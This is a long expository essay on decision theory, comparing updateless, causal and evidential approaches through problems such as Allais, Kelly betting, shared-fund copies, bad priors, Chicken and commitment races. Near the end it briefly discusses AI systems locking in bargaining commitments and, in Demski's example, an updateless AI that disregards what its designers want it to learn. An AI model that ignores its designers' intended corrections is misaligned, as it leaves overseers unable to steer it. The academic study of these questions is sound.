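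In a simple version, 2,000 players each face ten draws from a jar, and drawing a red ball is fatal. Half the jars have no red balls and half have 30% red. All 1,000 players with safe jars survive to choose between drawing again and taking the fixed risk, along with about 28 of the others. If everyone draws again, about 8 die. If everyone takes the fixed risk, about 103 die. Drawing again is a mistake for the 28, but there are so few of them because their jars were so dangerous.

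### A collider that keeps breaking down

After a mechanical failure delayed the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people suggested that the anthropic shadow could explain it. If a working collider would destroy the world, only people who had seen it fail would be left to discuss it.

Suppose the odds are a billion to one against the collider being deadly, and a harmless collider has a 1/5 chance of failing on each attempt. If the collider is deadly, survivors are certain to see it fail. On this reasoning, every failure multiplies the odds of a deadly collider by five, and after thirteen failures the collider is more likely than not to be deadly.

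A deadly collider has the same 1/5 chance of failing as a harmless one, because what it would do if it worked has no effect on its wiring. It is therefore a mistake to treat its failure as certain. A deadly collider leaves no observers when it works, but that doesn't increase the number who see it fail. Thirteen failures have a probability of (1/5)¹³ in either case, so the odds stay at a billion to one. UDT leads to the same conclusion, because that factor multiplies both possibilities in the part of the sum where the collider has failed thirteen times. Only a successful run would be informative, and it would be evidence of safety.

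Such a run of failures would still need an explanation, since the probability of it happening by chance is about one in 1.2 billion. Sabotage or a faulty part would be far more plausible than coincidence, and either would also give engineers a reason to expect the next attempt to fail.

People who believed that the collider was deadly might even want to use it, switching it on only after some other disaster, such as a nuclear attack. Every survivor would then live in a history without a nuclear attack. But the plan would kill the people who had lived through an attack without preventing any attacks, so it could appeal only to somebody who didn't count their deaths as a loss.

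### Quantum Russian roulette

The same attitude to death appears in a game based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which every possible result of a measurement happens on some branch of the universe. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* traces the idea of playing Russian roulette with such a measurement to Euan Squires in 1994. In a later version by Christian Szegedy, fifteen rich people die and one becomes much richer. Szegedy argued that each player wins on some branch, so all any of them would experience is going into a room and waking up $750,000 richer. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* quotes this argument to dispute it.

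Suppose there are sixteen players, each of whom stakes $50,000 and is equally likely to win. For an agent whose utility equals dollars and who counts death as a loss of *D* dollars, playing is worth

1/16 × $750,000 − 15/16 × D.

Playing has positive expected value only if *D*, the loss the agent assigns to death, is below $50,000. If *D* is $10 million, playing costs the agent about $9.3 million on average. UDT gives the same answer whether 15/16 is an ordinary chance of dying or the combined weight of the branches where the agent dies, because it multiplies *D* by 15/16 in both cases.

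An agent that cares only about how well things go on the branches where it survives leaves out the deaths and averages over what remains. It values the game at the full $750,000 and plays. It would also use the deadly device at any *D*. Switching between UDT and CDT changes none of this:

| What the agent cares about | UDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| All branches, with death costing $10 million | Refuse | Refuse |
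| All branches, with death no worse than not playing | Play | Play |
| Only the average over branches where it survives | Play | Play |

Both agents choose before the measurement, when neither has any evidence about the result. Szegedy's players assume in advance that they will survive, but CDT does not justify this assumption, because a CDT agent updates only on what it has already observed. Whether an agent plays depends on how it values the branches where it dies.

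Averaging over survivors violates the independence axiom, however, so updating can matter in other games. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between $100 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of $101 or death. After tails, an agent that updates compares $100 with $101 and takes the gamble. Before the toss, the policy of taking the $100 averages $50 over the branches where the agent survives. The policy of gambling averages only $33.67, because death removes half of the tails branches and so gives more weight to the heads branches, which pay nothing. An updateless agent with the same values therefore takes the $100.

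## Risk aversion over a whole policy and across copies

An agent that averages over the branches where it survives violates the independence axiom, and an agent that places a special value on certainty can violate it too. For such agents, updating can change what they choose even if nobody predicts or copies them and they forget nothing.

### Hammond's argument for independence

If an agent obeys the independence axiom and prefers gamble X to gamble Y, it also prefers a mix of X and any third gamble Z to a mix of Y and Z in the same proportions.

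The independence axiom matters because of a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. An agent that satisfies independence and three other axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The other three are completeness (the agent can compare any two gambles), transitivity (its preferences don't run in a circle) and continuity (a small enough change in the odds never reverses a strict preference). Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent two thousand years trying to derive from the other postulates before they found consistent geometries without it.

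In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that independence follows from the way a rational agent treats its plans. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, summarises Hammond's paper of the same name. In the core of the argument, a draw either gives the agent Z and ends there, or lets it choose between X and Y. If the agent prefers X to Y and considers only what is still possible, it takes X when it reaches the choice. If it keeps to its plans, it must have planned to take X. If the order of events doesn't matter, that plan is equivalent to the package containing X, so the agent must prefer that package to the one containing Y.

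In economics, dynamic consistency means keeping to one's plans, and consequentialism (unrelated to the ethical theory) means considering only what is still possible. An agent that breaks the axiom has to give up at least one of them. If it updates, it abandons some of its plans, whereas if it follows a policy chosen at the start, it keeps to its plans but lets its choices depend on things that can no longer happen.

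### The Allais problem in two stages

The best-known challenge to the independence axiom comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a million euros for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of a million. The two problems differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays a million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Under the axiom, this shared part should make no difference to which option people prefer.

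Buchak's risk-weighted utility, which Solomon applied to the Frustrater, permits this pattern. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, reports that Buchak considers *r*(*p*) = *p*² a reasonable way to weight probabilities. With this weight, the value of a gamble is the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. If nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the four options are worth:

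| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% a million, 10% five million, 1% nothing | 0.99² + 0.10² | 0.9901 |
| 11% a million | 0.11² | 0.0121 |
| 10% five million | 2 × 0.10² | 0.0200 |

The agent prefers the sure million in one problem and the chance of five million in the other, as most people do. It prefers the sure million because the 1% risk of nothing lowers the gamble's value by 0.0199, while the 10% chance of an extra four million adds only 0.01.

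Suppose the problem with the sure million has two stages. A draw gives the agent a million with probability 89%. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a million and a ticket with a 10/11 chance of five million. Before the draw, a plan to take the million is worth 1 and a plan to take the ticket is worth 0.9901. But if the agent reaches the choice and updates, the ticket is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, against 1 for the million, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the ticket.

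Someone who knows this can profit from it. If the agent starts out committed to the ticket, it will pay a small fee before the draw to switch to the million, then another to switch back if it reaches the choice. It then has the ticket it started with and has paid twice. An agent that foresees its change of mind avoids this trap, but it would still give up to 0.0099 units of utility in every outcome to have the ticket withdrawn. Kendiukhov originally wrote that such a "sophisticated" chooser was immune to money pumps, but corrected this after Elliott Thornley pointed out that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free.

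An agent that keeps its policy takes the million and pays nobody. If the 89% branch paid nothing instead, the agent's policy would be to take the ticket, even though it would face the same two options at the choice. An agent that maximised expected utility with the same utilities would take the ticket in both cases, because the ticket's expected utility is 20/11, or about 1.82.

### Resolute choice and its critics

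The philosopher Edward McClennen defended keeping to the plan in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser, in McClennen's term, evaluates the whole decision tree at the start, adopts the best plan and carries it out without reevaluating it. Under UDT, agents should act the same way even if they never made a plan, as when someone first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed.

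Thornley objects to resolute choice with a dilemma from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. If the agent in the Allais problem still prefers the ticket when it takes the million, it is acting against its own preferences. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, its success doesn't vindicate the preferences it started with. Another reader of Kendiukhov's essay pointed out that we object to money pumps because they leave the agent with less than it could have had, and that someone who turns down an option they currently prefer also ends up with less, by their own standards.

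Kendiukhov replies that the agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, so they neither change nor conflict with what it does. This is consistent, but it means the agent can't compare the million with the ticket until it knows what else might have happened. In the Allais problem, if the other branch pays a million, the best policy is to take the million when the chance of reaching the choice was below about 22% and the ticket when it was higher.

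The answer can therefore depend on where the problem begins. Suppose the agent had an even chance of reaching the choice and would otherwise have received a million. Its policy is to take the ticket. Then it remembers an earlier draw, which gave it a 20% chance of playing and an 80% chance of receiving a million. Counting from that draw, it had a 10% chance of reaching the choice, and its policy is to take the million. One critic of resolute choice objected that it needs a special moment when the agent fixes its strategy, and that such moments exist in textbook problems but rarely in life. UDT starts from the prior, so it gives a definite answer only if the agent has a definite prior.

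### Eight bets, one at a time

Keeping to a policy can also make a risk-averse agent bolder. Suppose an agent uses the weight *p*², its utility equals dollars, and it can bet on a fair coin that wins it $150 or loses it $100. The bet has an average gain of $25, but to this agent it is worth

−100 + 250 × 0.5² = −$37.50,

so the agent refuses. A package of eight such bets on separate tosses is worth about $3.62 to the same agent, because wins and losses partly cancel out. A package of a hundred is worth about $1,796.

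An agent that updates refuses all eight bets if they come one at a time. When it reaches the last bet, its earlier winnings are the same whether it accepts or refuses, so they don't affect its choice, and it refuses. It can foresee this at the seventh bet, so it treats that bet as the last and refuses it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet. An agent that compares policies sees that accepting all eight is better than refusing them all.

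Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that risk aversion makes little difference over a lifetime of gambles. Wilkinson points out that even the most compelling arguments of this kind rely on resolute choice, and finds many exceptions. A risk-averse agent can still choose cautiously when the options have the same average value, when the stakes are very high, or when it is near the end of its life. Some forms of risk aversion don't fade however many gambles the agent faces.

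### How the axiom led to UDT

Before he proposed UDT, Dai argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that the independence axiom makes sense when the alternatives are different possible worlds, since only one of them is real, but not when they are different places in the same world.

His example involves an agent that is copied in its sleep. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The agent wants at least one of the two to receive a vaccine that works. If exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be the one, pressing A in both rooms succeeds half the time, as does pressing B in both. Tossing a coin in each room to choose between A and B succeeds three-quarters of the time,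 and pressing C in both rooms always succeeds.

Neither copy can assign a utility to "I receive vaccine A", because its value depends on what the other copy receives. Dai considered describing the results for both copies together instead. That works, but the probability of being the original then has no role in the decision. UDT does this by assigning utilities to whole histories.

Nesov replied that the problem extends to ordinary uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. Suppose history can go two ways with equal probability, with a different agent in each. Each agent can produce either 5 units of what it wants or 8 units of what the other wants. Before it is settled which way history goes, each can expect an average of 2.5 units if both produce for themselves and 4 if each produces for the other. Nesov concluded that agents should choose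 whole strategies rather than separate acts. Dai wrote up UDT two months later and has since said that this discussion informed it.

Another participant objected that if possible futures seem to interact, the agent has described them wrongly. This is a good defense of the independence axiom. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that prefers keeping $100 to losing it may still adopt a policy of paying. This doesn't violate independence, because the axiom compares packages that share the same third gamble, and here what happens on heads depends on whether the agent would pay on tails.

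### Do updateless agents need the axiom?

Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on updateless decision-making, goes further than Dai. In a 2022 comment that Kendiukhov quotes, he writes that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once they have observed that they aren't in them. An updateless agent keeps caring about those worlds, so those arguments don't show that it should obey the independence axiom.

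Garrabrant's alternative, geometric rationality, multiplies the satisfaction of different interests where expected utility theory would add it. He illustrates it with a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city, while Alice likes California as much as Boston. Suppose they choose the plan with the highest product of their expected utilities, and their utilities are as follows.

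| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 10 |

If Bob has no chance of the job in California, Boston scores 2 × 4 = 8 and Atlanta scores 3 × 2 = 6, so Alice and Bob choose Boston. If he has an 80% chance of the job, they compare two plans for what to do if he doesn't get it. Planning on Atlanta gives Alice an expected 2.2 and Bob 8.4, for a product of 18.48. Planning on Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. They plan on Atlanta because Bob already benefits from the chance of California.

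When the job falls through, a couple who update go to Boston, while a couple who keep to their policy go to Atlanta and won't pay anything to switch. Under the policy, Bob gives up something he wants for a benefit he might have had. Whether that is fair to him is much the same question as whether to pay Omega.

Standard UDT doesn't go this far, because it ranks policies by expected utility and so its ranking obeys the independence axiom. One reader of Kendiukhov's essay made this objection, adding that UDT appears to break the axiom only if we look at its acts one at a time. Kendiukhov later distinguished between how an agent works out the possible results of each option and how it ranks those results. CDT, EDT and UDT differ on how to work out the results, while the independence axiom concerns how to rank them, so any of these theories can be combined with a ranking that obeys the axiom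 or one that breaks it.

Garrabrant's claim is best read as allowing UDT's formula to change, because Hammond's argument doesn't commit an agent to the axiom if the agent rejects one of the argument's premises. But removing an argument for expected utility doesn't show that an updateless agent should use something else. Dai had called expected utility a "temporary placeholder" for dealing with mathematical uncertainty in UDT, and says the problem is still open as far as he knows.

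### What the Allais pattern proves

Kendiukhov argues that people who choose in the Allais pattern are reasoning well, because someone with a large safety net can reasonably take more risk in the remaining branch. A reader noticed that people do the opposite, playing safe when the shared 89% branch pays a million and taking the risk when it pays nothing. Buchak's weights fit this behavior, but on her account people are cautious because the gamble would give up a certainty.

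Thornley offers an explanation that leaves the axiom intact, arguing that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply getting nothing, because it brings extra disappointment. Kendiukhov answers that any pattern of choice will satisfy the axiom if we may redescribe outcomes this freely. Another reader suggested a test in which the money goes to someone else and the person choosing never learns the result, so disappointment can't explain the choice. Readers who tried the test on themselves gave different answers about what they would choose.

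In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz explains why redescribing outcomes is also a problem for defenders of expected utility. Their usual arguments put the same outcome at several points in a decision tree. But if an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, such as which options it turned down, the same outcome may not be able to occur at more than one point. Schwarz suggests starting with an agent that cares only about money, for which the trees make sense. If expected utility is the right rule for that agent, it is plausibly the simplest candidate for a rule that covers every agent. He admits that this last step is only an inference to the best explanation.

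### Kelly betting

Kendiukhov also draws on ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, which evaluates gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. Suppose a fair coin flip either increases a gambler's stake by 50% or reduces it by 40%. Staking everything gains 5% a round on average, but that average comes from a few extremely lucky runs. One win and one loss together multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 wins and 50 losses, about half a percent of the original wealth is left.

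The Kelly criterion sets the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth, which in this game is a quarter of the gambler's wealth each round. One win and one loss then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so 50 wins and 50 losses leave the gambler 86% richer.

Kendiukhov presents Kelly betting as a case of resolute choice that breaks the independence axiom. But as a reader replied, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth makes the same bets while maximising expected utility. The agent is also never tempted to deviate, because staking a quarter of its wealth is best in every round, whatever happened before. UDT and CDT both recommend this stake. Kendiukhov answers that his theory differs from logarithmic utility in other settings, such as repeated bets of a fixed size, where it implies risk neutrality. Even if he is right, Kelly betting itself gives no reason to reject the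 axiom.

### One coin, a hundred copies

The two theories can differ on Kelly betting if several copies bet from a shared fund. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each control one unit of a shared fund of 100, and each copy's utility is the logarithm of the total. Each may stake any part of its unit on a single coin toss that decides all their bets. Heads pays 1.5 for each unit staked, and tails loses the stake.

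If every copy stakes a fraction *x*, the policy is worth

0.5 × ln(100 + 150x) + 0.5 × ln(100 − 100x).

This is highest at *x* = 1/6. The fund then grows to 125 on heads and falls to about 83.3 on tails, and the agent values this gamble the same as a certain 102.1. UDT chooses this stake, and so does EDT if each copy treats its own stake as evidence of what the others will stake.

A CDT copy that assumes the others will stay out sees only its own unit at risk. Losing it would reduce the fund from 100 to 99, and over so small a change logarithmic utility is nearly risk-neutral, so the copy stakes its whole unit. If all the copies reason this way, they lose the entire fund when the coin lands tails.

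The CDT copy's mistake was to mispredict what the others would do. The best total stake is 16.67 units. If a copy correctly predicts the others' stakes, it stakes whatever is needed to reach that total, up to its own limit of one unit. The table shows how much its stake depends on what it expects the others to stake.

| Stake expected from each other copy | Best reply | Fund after tails if every copy does this |
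|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.83 | 17.3 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 83.3 |
| 0.17 | 0 | 100 |

A CDT agent that expects its copies to act alike can consistently expect only that everyone stakes 1/6, which is a CDT equilibrium. The total stake is 16.67 in every equilibrium, so the copies can't get stuck in a bad one, as the forgetful agent did when choosing between A and B. But an error of less than 0.01 in what each copy expects every other copy to stake can lead all of them to stake everything. Deliberation works better if the copies adjust gradually, as in Joyce's account. Each then has reason to raise its stake when the total it expects is too low and to lower it when that total is too high, so small enough steps lead them all to 1/6.

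The disagreement depends on the copies sharing one coin. If each copy's bet depended on a separate toss, wins and losses would mostly cancel out, and staking nearly everything would leave the fund at about 125, with a standard deviation of about 12.5. UDT and CDT agents would then both stake almost their whole unit. The UDT agent would hold back a tiny amount because logarithmic utility makes total ruin infinitely bad, and a hundred tails, though very unlikely, are possible.

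The shared fund is equally important. If each copy kept its own money and cared only about the logarithm of that amount, CDT would also recommend staking 1/6, because each copy would see its entire fortune at risk. UDT is more cautious than a CDT agent with mistaken expectations only because it treats a hundred small bets on one toss as one large bet.

### Two copies that must answer differently

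The copies do best by acting alike in the shared-fund problem, but other problems require them to act differently, much like the agent that had to give different answers to a red card and a green one. In the problem that led Dai to revise UDT, one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, and each answers A or B. Each receives $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

| Policy | Total received |
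|---|---|
| A on seeing 1, A on seeing 2 | $0 |
| A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2 | $20 |
| B on seeing 1, A on seeing 2 | $20 |
| B on seeing 1, B on seeing 2 | $0 |

The original version of UDT picks each answer separately and rates A and B equally. If it breaks ties in alphabetical order, both copies answer A and get nothing.

The revised version compares the four policies. Two are tied for best, but both copies make the same comparison and break the tie in the same way, so they select the same policy and carry out different parts of it. Better tie-breaking alone would not have fixed the original version, because a copy that evaluated only its own answer could not tell what the other copy would do, even if "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" were worth more than the reverse.

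Under CDT, either successful policy is an equilibrium, but the copies have no way to settle on one without an agreement. A copy that thinks the other is equally likely to answer A or B is indifferent between the two answers, and copies that choose at random succeed only half the time.

The same correction lets an agent spread risk among its copies. If the rooms in Dai's vaccine problem had numbers on the doors, a UDT agent wouldn't need button C. Its policy could be to press A in room 1 and B in room 2, which guarantees that one copy gets the vaccine that works.

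### Distant choosers and risk neutrality

If an agent has enough copies, its risk aversion may make no practical difference. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that this is true of people who follow EDT when they make moral choices. Suppose you can either save one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel that saves 38 people with probability 1/37 and otherwise nobody. The wheel saves about 1.03 people on average, but a risk-averse person who weights a probability *p* as *p*² values it at only 38 × (1/37)², or about 0.03 lives, and so saves the one person.

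Suppose many people elsewhere face similar choices and think as you do. Under EDT, your choice is evidence about theirs, so you are in effect choosing between many certain rescues and many spins. The more spins, the closer their average result is likely to be to 1.03. With the weight *p*², the spins become the better choice once roughly 16,500 people, including you, choose alike. A weak correlation between your choice and theirs is enough if there are enough such people and those who tend to choose the opposite are in the minority.

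Wilkinson concedes that the argument is incomplete if the number of choosers is finite. For any given number, some agents are risk-averse enough to keep choosing the safe option. Exponential utility functions, whose risk aversion doesn't depend on how much value already exists, can keep an agent cautious however large the number is.

The argument is stronger if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people like you, as several leading theories in cosmology imply. Both options then produce an infinite total, so Wilkinson compares their totals within a sphere that grows from some starting point. One outcome is better than another if its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher, whatever the starting point. The option with the higher average is certain to produce the better outcome by this test, so even a very cautious agent prefers it. If the two averages are equal, the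 higher total keeps switching between the options, and the method usually can't rank them.

A moderate probability that the universe is infinite is enough for the argument, unless your utility has an upper limit or you ignore fairly small probabilities. Wilkinson thinks that views of this kind would have to be bizarrely extreme to escape the conclusion. Readers who find risk neutrality absurd can instead take the argument as a reason to reject EDT.

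How far the argument applies to UDT depends on what counts as dependence. UDT counts everyone whose choices correlate with the agent's, as EDT does, if dependence is evidential, but only those whose decisions come from the same reasoning if it is logical. In an infinite universe, the agent would still have infinitely many exact duplicates, so the argument would apply on either reading. In a finite universe, the agent might have few duplicates or none, so on the logical reading it could remain risk averse.

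Wilkinson limits the argument to moral choices because people thinking about their own interests may reasonably ignore what happens to strangers far away. A UDT agent can't single out one of its duplicates as "me", so if it adds up their winnings, the argument may extend to its private gambles. A CDT agent holds the other choosers' acts fixed, so it can't appeal to the combined result of their choices.

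The argument also assumes that the choosers' outcomes don't all depend on the same chance event. Wilkinson uses a version of the law of large numbers that allows outcomes to be correlated, provided the correlation fades between choosers who are far enough apart. This condition is plausible if a rescue depends on local currents, but less so if the uncertainty is about something that is the same everywhere, such as the chemistry of a new drug.

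Suppose each doctor can either save one patient for certain or use a drug that has an even chance of saving three. If the drug's results are independent across doctors, an agent with the weight *p*² prefers the drug once at least three doctors make the same choice. If the drug works for all the doctors or for none, using it is worth 3 × 0.5², or 0.75 lives, per doctor, however many doctors there are. A UDT agent with this weight would then choose the certain rescue, even with infinitely many copies.

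## How far the advantage depends on the prior

In every case where UDT has outperformed CDT, the agent's prior has matched the problem. For example, Omega's coin was fair, and the agent gave each side a probability of 1/2. Outside textbook problems, nothing guarantees this match, and if the prior is poor, the policy that looks best under it may do badly.

### Responding to evidence without updating

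As the urn example showed, a UDT agent can use evidence without updating on it. A scam discussed in Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* is a good test case. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, a psychologist tosses a coin, asks for $5 if it lands tails, and gives $1,000,000 if it lands heads to anyone who would have paid. A swindler could imitate this by tossing a coin until it lands tails and only then approaching the agent. Barnett replies that this is a different decision problem, in which the best policy is to keep the $5.

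The agent may not know which of the two it has met. Suppose its prior gives each a probability of 1/2, and the same person comes back every day with a new toss. An honest psychologist will need *n* tails in a row to ask for money on *n* days running, which has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. The swindler asks every day. Paying on day *n* is therefore worth about

0.5 × (1/2ⁿ) × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5,

which is positive up to day 17 and negative from day 18. A UDT agent hands over at most $85 and then refuses, although it never revises its prior.

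In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, and Soto agrees that it can learn. But the agent's prior determines how it will respond to everything it learns, and no evidence can correct that prior.

### A possibility that evidence can't remove

Suppose a reliable predictor asks for $100 and says that it would have given the agent $1 million in some other possible state of the world, provided the agent would pay in this one. If the prior gave that state a probability of *q* and the present one 1 − *q*, paying is worth

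q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $100,

which is positive whenever *q* is above about 1 in 10,000. The agent may since have found overwhelming evidence that the other state isn't actual. It still pays, because the reward depends on what it would do after seeing exactly that evidence.

UDT's defenders want this behaviour if the prior was sensible. But suppose the prior gave the other state a probability of 1% when a careful thinker would have given it one in a million. The UDT agent values its policy at $9,901, while the careful thinker values it at −$99. A CDT agent with the same poor prior loses nothing, because it has ruled out the other state.

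The losses can also add up. Demski (2024) imagines in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 a week. Unlike the psychologist's daily tosses, these visits bring no new evidence, so the agent pays for as long as Omega asks. After two years it has paid $10,400.

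A possibility like No-mega, which rewards people for refusing Omega, can also stop a UDT agent from paying when it should. Demski's example is Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone who updates. If the lizards would give $1 million to an agent that refuses Omega on Earth, a UDT agent will refuse if its prior gave Lizard World a probability above about half a percent, even though it can see that it lives on Earth.

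One reader replied that odd priors mislead updating agents too. An agent might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. No experience would change the agent's mind, so it would never eat an apple. Demski accepts this but thinks UDT is significantly worse off because it has both problems, whereas an updating agent can stop worrying about lizards once it has looked around.

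### Soto's trade-off

The choice of prior matters even more when other agents can predict an agent's policy. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) gives one driver, Alice, a score of 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but has predicted Alice's policy and chooses the best response to it.

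If Alice would swerve on seeing the other driver dare, a driver who predicts this dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. A CDT driver swerves when she sees the other car coming, so a predictor can always make her swerve by daring. But some drivers may be "crazy", meaning that they dare whatever Alice's policy is. If Alice's prior gives this a probability of *c*, the expected value of daring is −10*c* and that of swerving is −1. UDT therefore recommends daring if *c* is below 1/10 and swerving if it is above.

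Soto sees this as one case of a general trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns can fit them to the facts, but others can steer it by choosing what it learns. An agent that fixes its acts in advance can't be steered in this way, but it may fail to use information that would have saved it from a crash. Which is better depends on how likely each kind of situation is, and the agent needs a prior to judge that.

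Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Others can still exploit the agent if that decision depends on what it has learned, and otherwise the prior has already determined which information the agent will use.

Soto compares a firmly updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on the prior being right. As in Kelly betting, more cautious agents may last longer. But agents that always adapt may lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

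### Commitment races

Now suppose both drivers are updateless. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already settled on daring, and otherwise expects the other to swerve. Under that prior, daring is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so both settle on daring and crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents that care only about consequences have a strong incentive to fix their policies before they learn about one another. "Before" refers to what an agent has worked out, not to clock time. In a game of Chicken, a driver who thinks hard about what the other will do may find a good reason to swerve, and an opponent who can foresee this will drive straight. Each agent therefore gains by committing while it knows little, although all of them would be better off if everyone first thought for longer.

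Agents that mean to be fair can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose A and B can each get at most 10 units of something, and every unit A takes beyond 5 reduces B's maximum by 2. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives A 5 units and B 10. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, or about 6.67 units each. If A is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each sees the other's demand as bullying.

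In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky proposes accepting unfair demands only some of the time. If B demands 10, A can agree with a probability just below 2/3, so that B expects slightly less than the 6.67 units A considers fair. B then gains nothing by demanding more, but the two still fail to agree in about a third of cases. The method also can't deter an opponent that made its commitment without considering how A would respond. Dai answered that it was unclear how to turn this reasoning into a general decision theory. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists commitment races among the unsolved problems.

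Another approach is to make conflict less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to how agents bargain that would leave every agent better off if all adopted them. The two drivers might agree in advance to replace any crash with a fine worth −3. This helps both if they drive as they would have without the agreement. If the smaller loss makes them bolder, they will dare whenever they think the chance of meeting another committed driver is below 1/3, instead of 1/10, so they may clash more often.

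### Betting on a digit of π

Omega can also use a mathematical fact in place of the coin. Suppose it asks for $100 because the trillionth digit of π is even, and would have given the agent $10,000 if the digit had been odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, so paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin. Once the agent calculates the digit, it knows that an odd digit is logically impossible. It will still pay if it uses a prior from before the calculation.

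Such a prior is easy to imagine for the trillionth digit of π but not for the first. Any agent able to understand the offer can quickly work out that π begins with 3, so it may never have understood the offer while being unsure of the digit. The problem is worse for more fundamental facts, such as whether there are infinitely many primes. An agent unsure of that would have to lack much of the mathematics it needs to reason about anything. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply such a prior either, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

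This affects any agent with limited computing power, even if nobody offers it bets on π. The agent has to calculate to find a good policy, and in doing so it learns mathematical facts, including facts about what other programs will do. By choosing how long to calculate before it fixes its policy, it in effect chooses its prior. If it fixes the policy too early, it relies on crude guesses. If it waits too long, it may discover that its opponent will dare, and swerve as a result.

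One participant in the discussion of Soto's essay suggested that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would refuse bets on π, but the participant considered these bets too rare to matter.

Soto raised two objections. The first is that there may be no sharp line between calculating and observing. For example, an agent that looks up a digit of π in a table learns a mathematical fact by observation. The second, more serious objection is that other agents may not follow the same rule. A driver who works out by calculation alone that the opponent will dare has good reason to swerve, so the opponent still gains by committing first.

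### Updating on some things but not others

An agent can also be updateless for a while and then update. Demski considers requiring an agent to take every fact into account eventually. The agent would do this by following UDT with a prior that lags behind what it knows. In the weekly game, such an agent pays Omega for a time and then stops. The table compares different delays over two years, first if the prior of 1/2 for heads was right and then if the right probability was only 1 in 1,000.

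| Weeks before updating on the toss | Expected gain if heads had probability 1/2 | Expected gain if heads had probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | $49,500 | −$899 |
| 104 | $514,800 | −$9,350 |

A shorter delay limits the damage from a bad prior but gives up most of the gain from a good one. The best delay depends on the agent's own belief about how reliable its prior is.

An agent's prior can be poor because it leaves out a possibility. Macé and colleagues suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans to dare. Then she sees the other driver dare, and the possibility occurs to her. An "open-minded" agent asks what prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 20%, daring is worth −2 and swerving −1, so she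 swerves.

A predictor can exploit Alice's willingness to reconsider. An ordinary driver who foresees that daring will change her mind will dare, and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by refusing to reconsider, but then she would crash into any crazy driver she met. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from such exploitation. They prefer the open-minded policy.

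Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, gives an example in which an updateless agent disregards what its designers want it to learn. An AI system thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will soon find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world counts, UDT follows the evidence, because doing so is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50.

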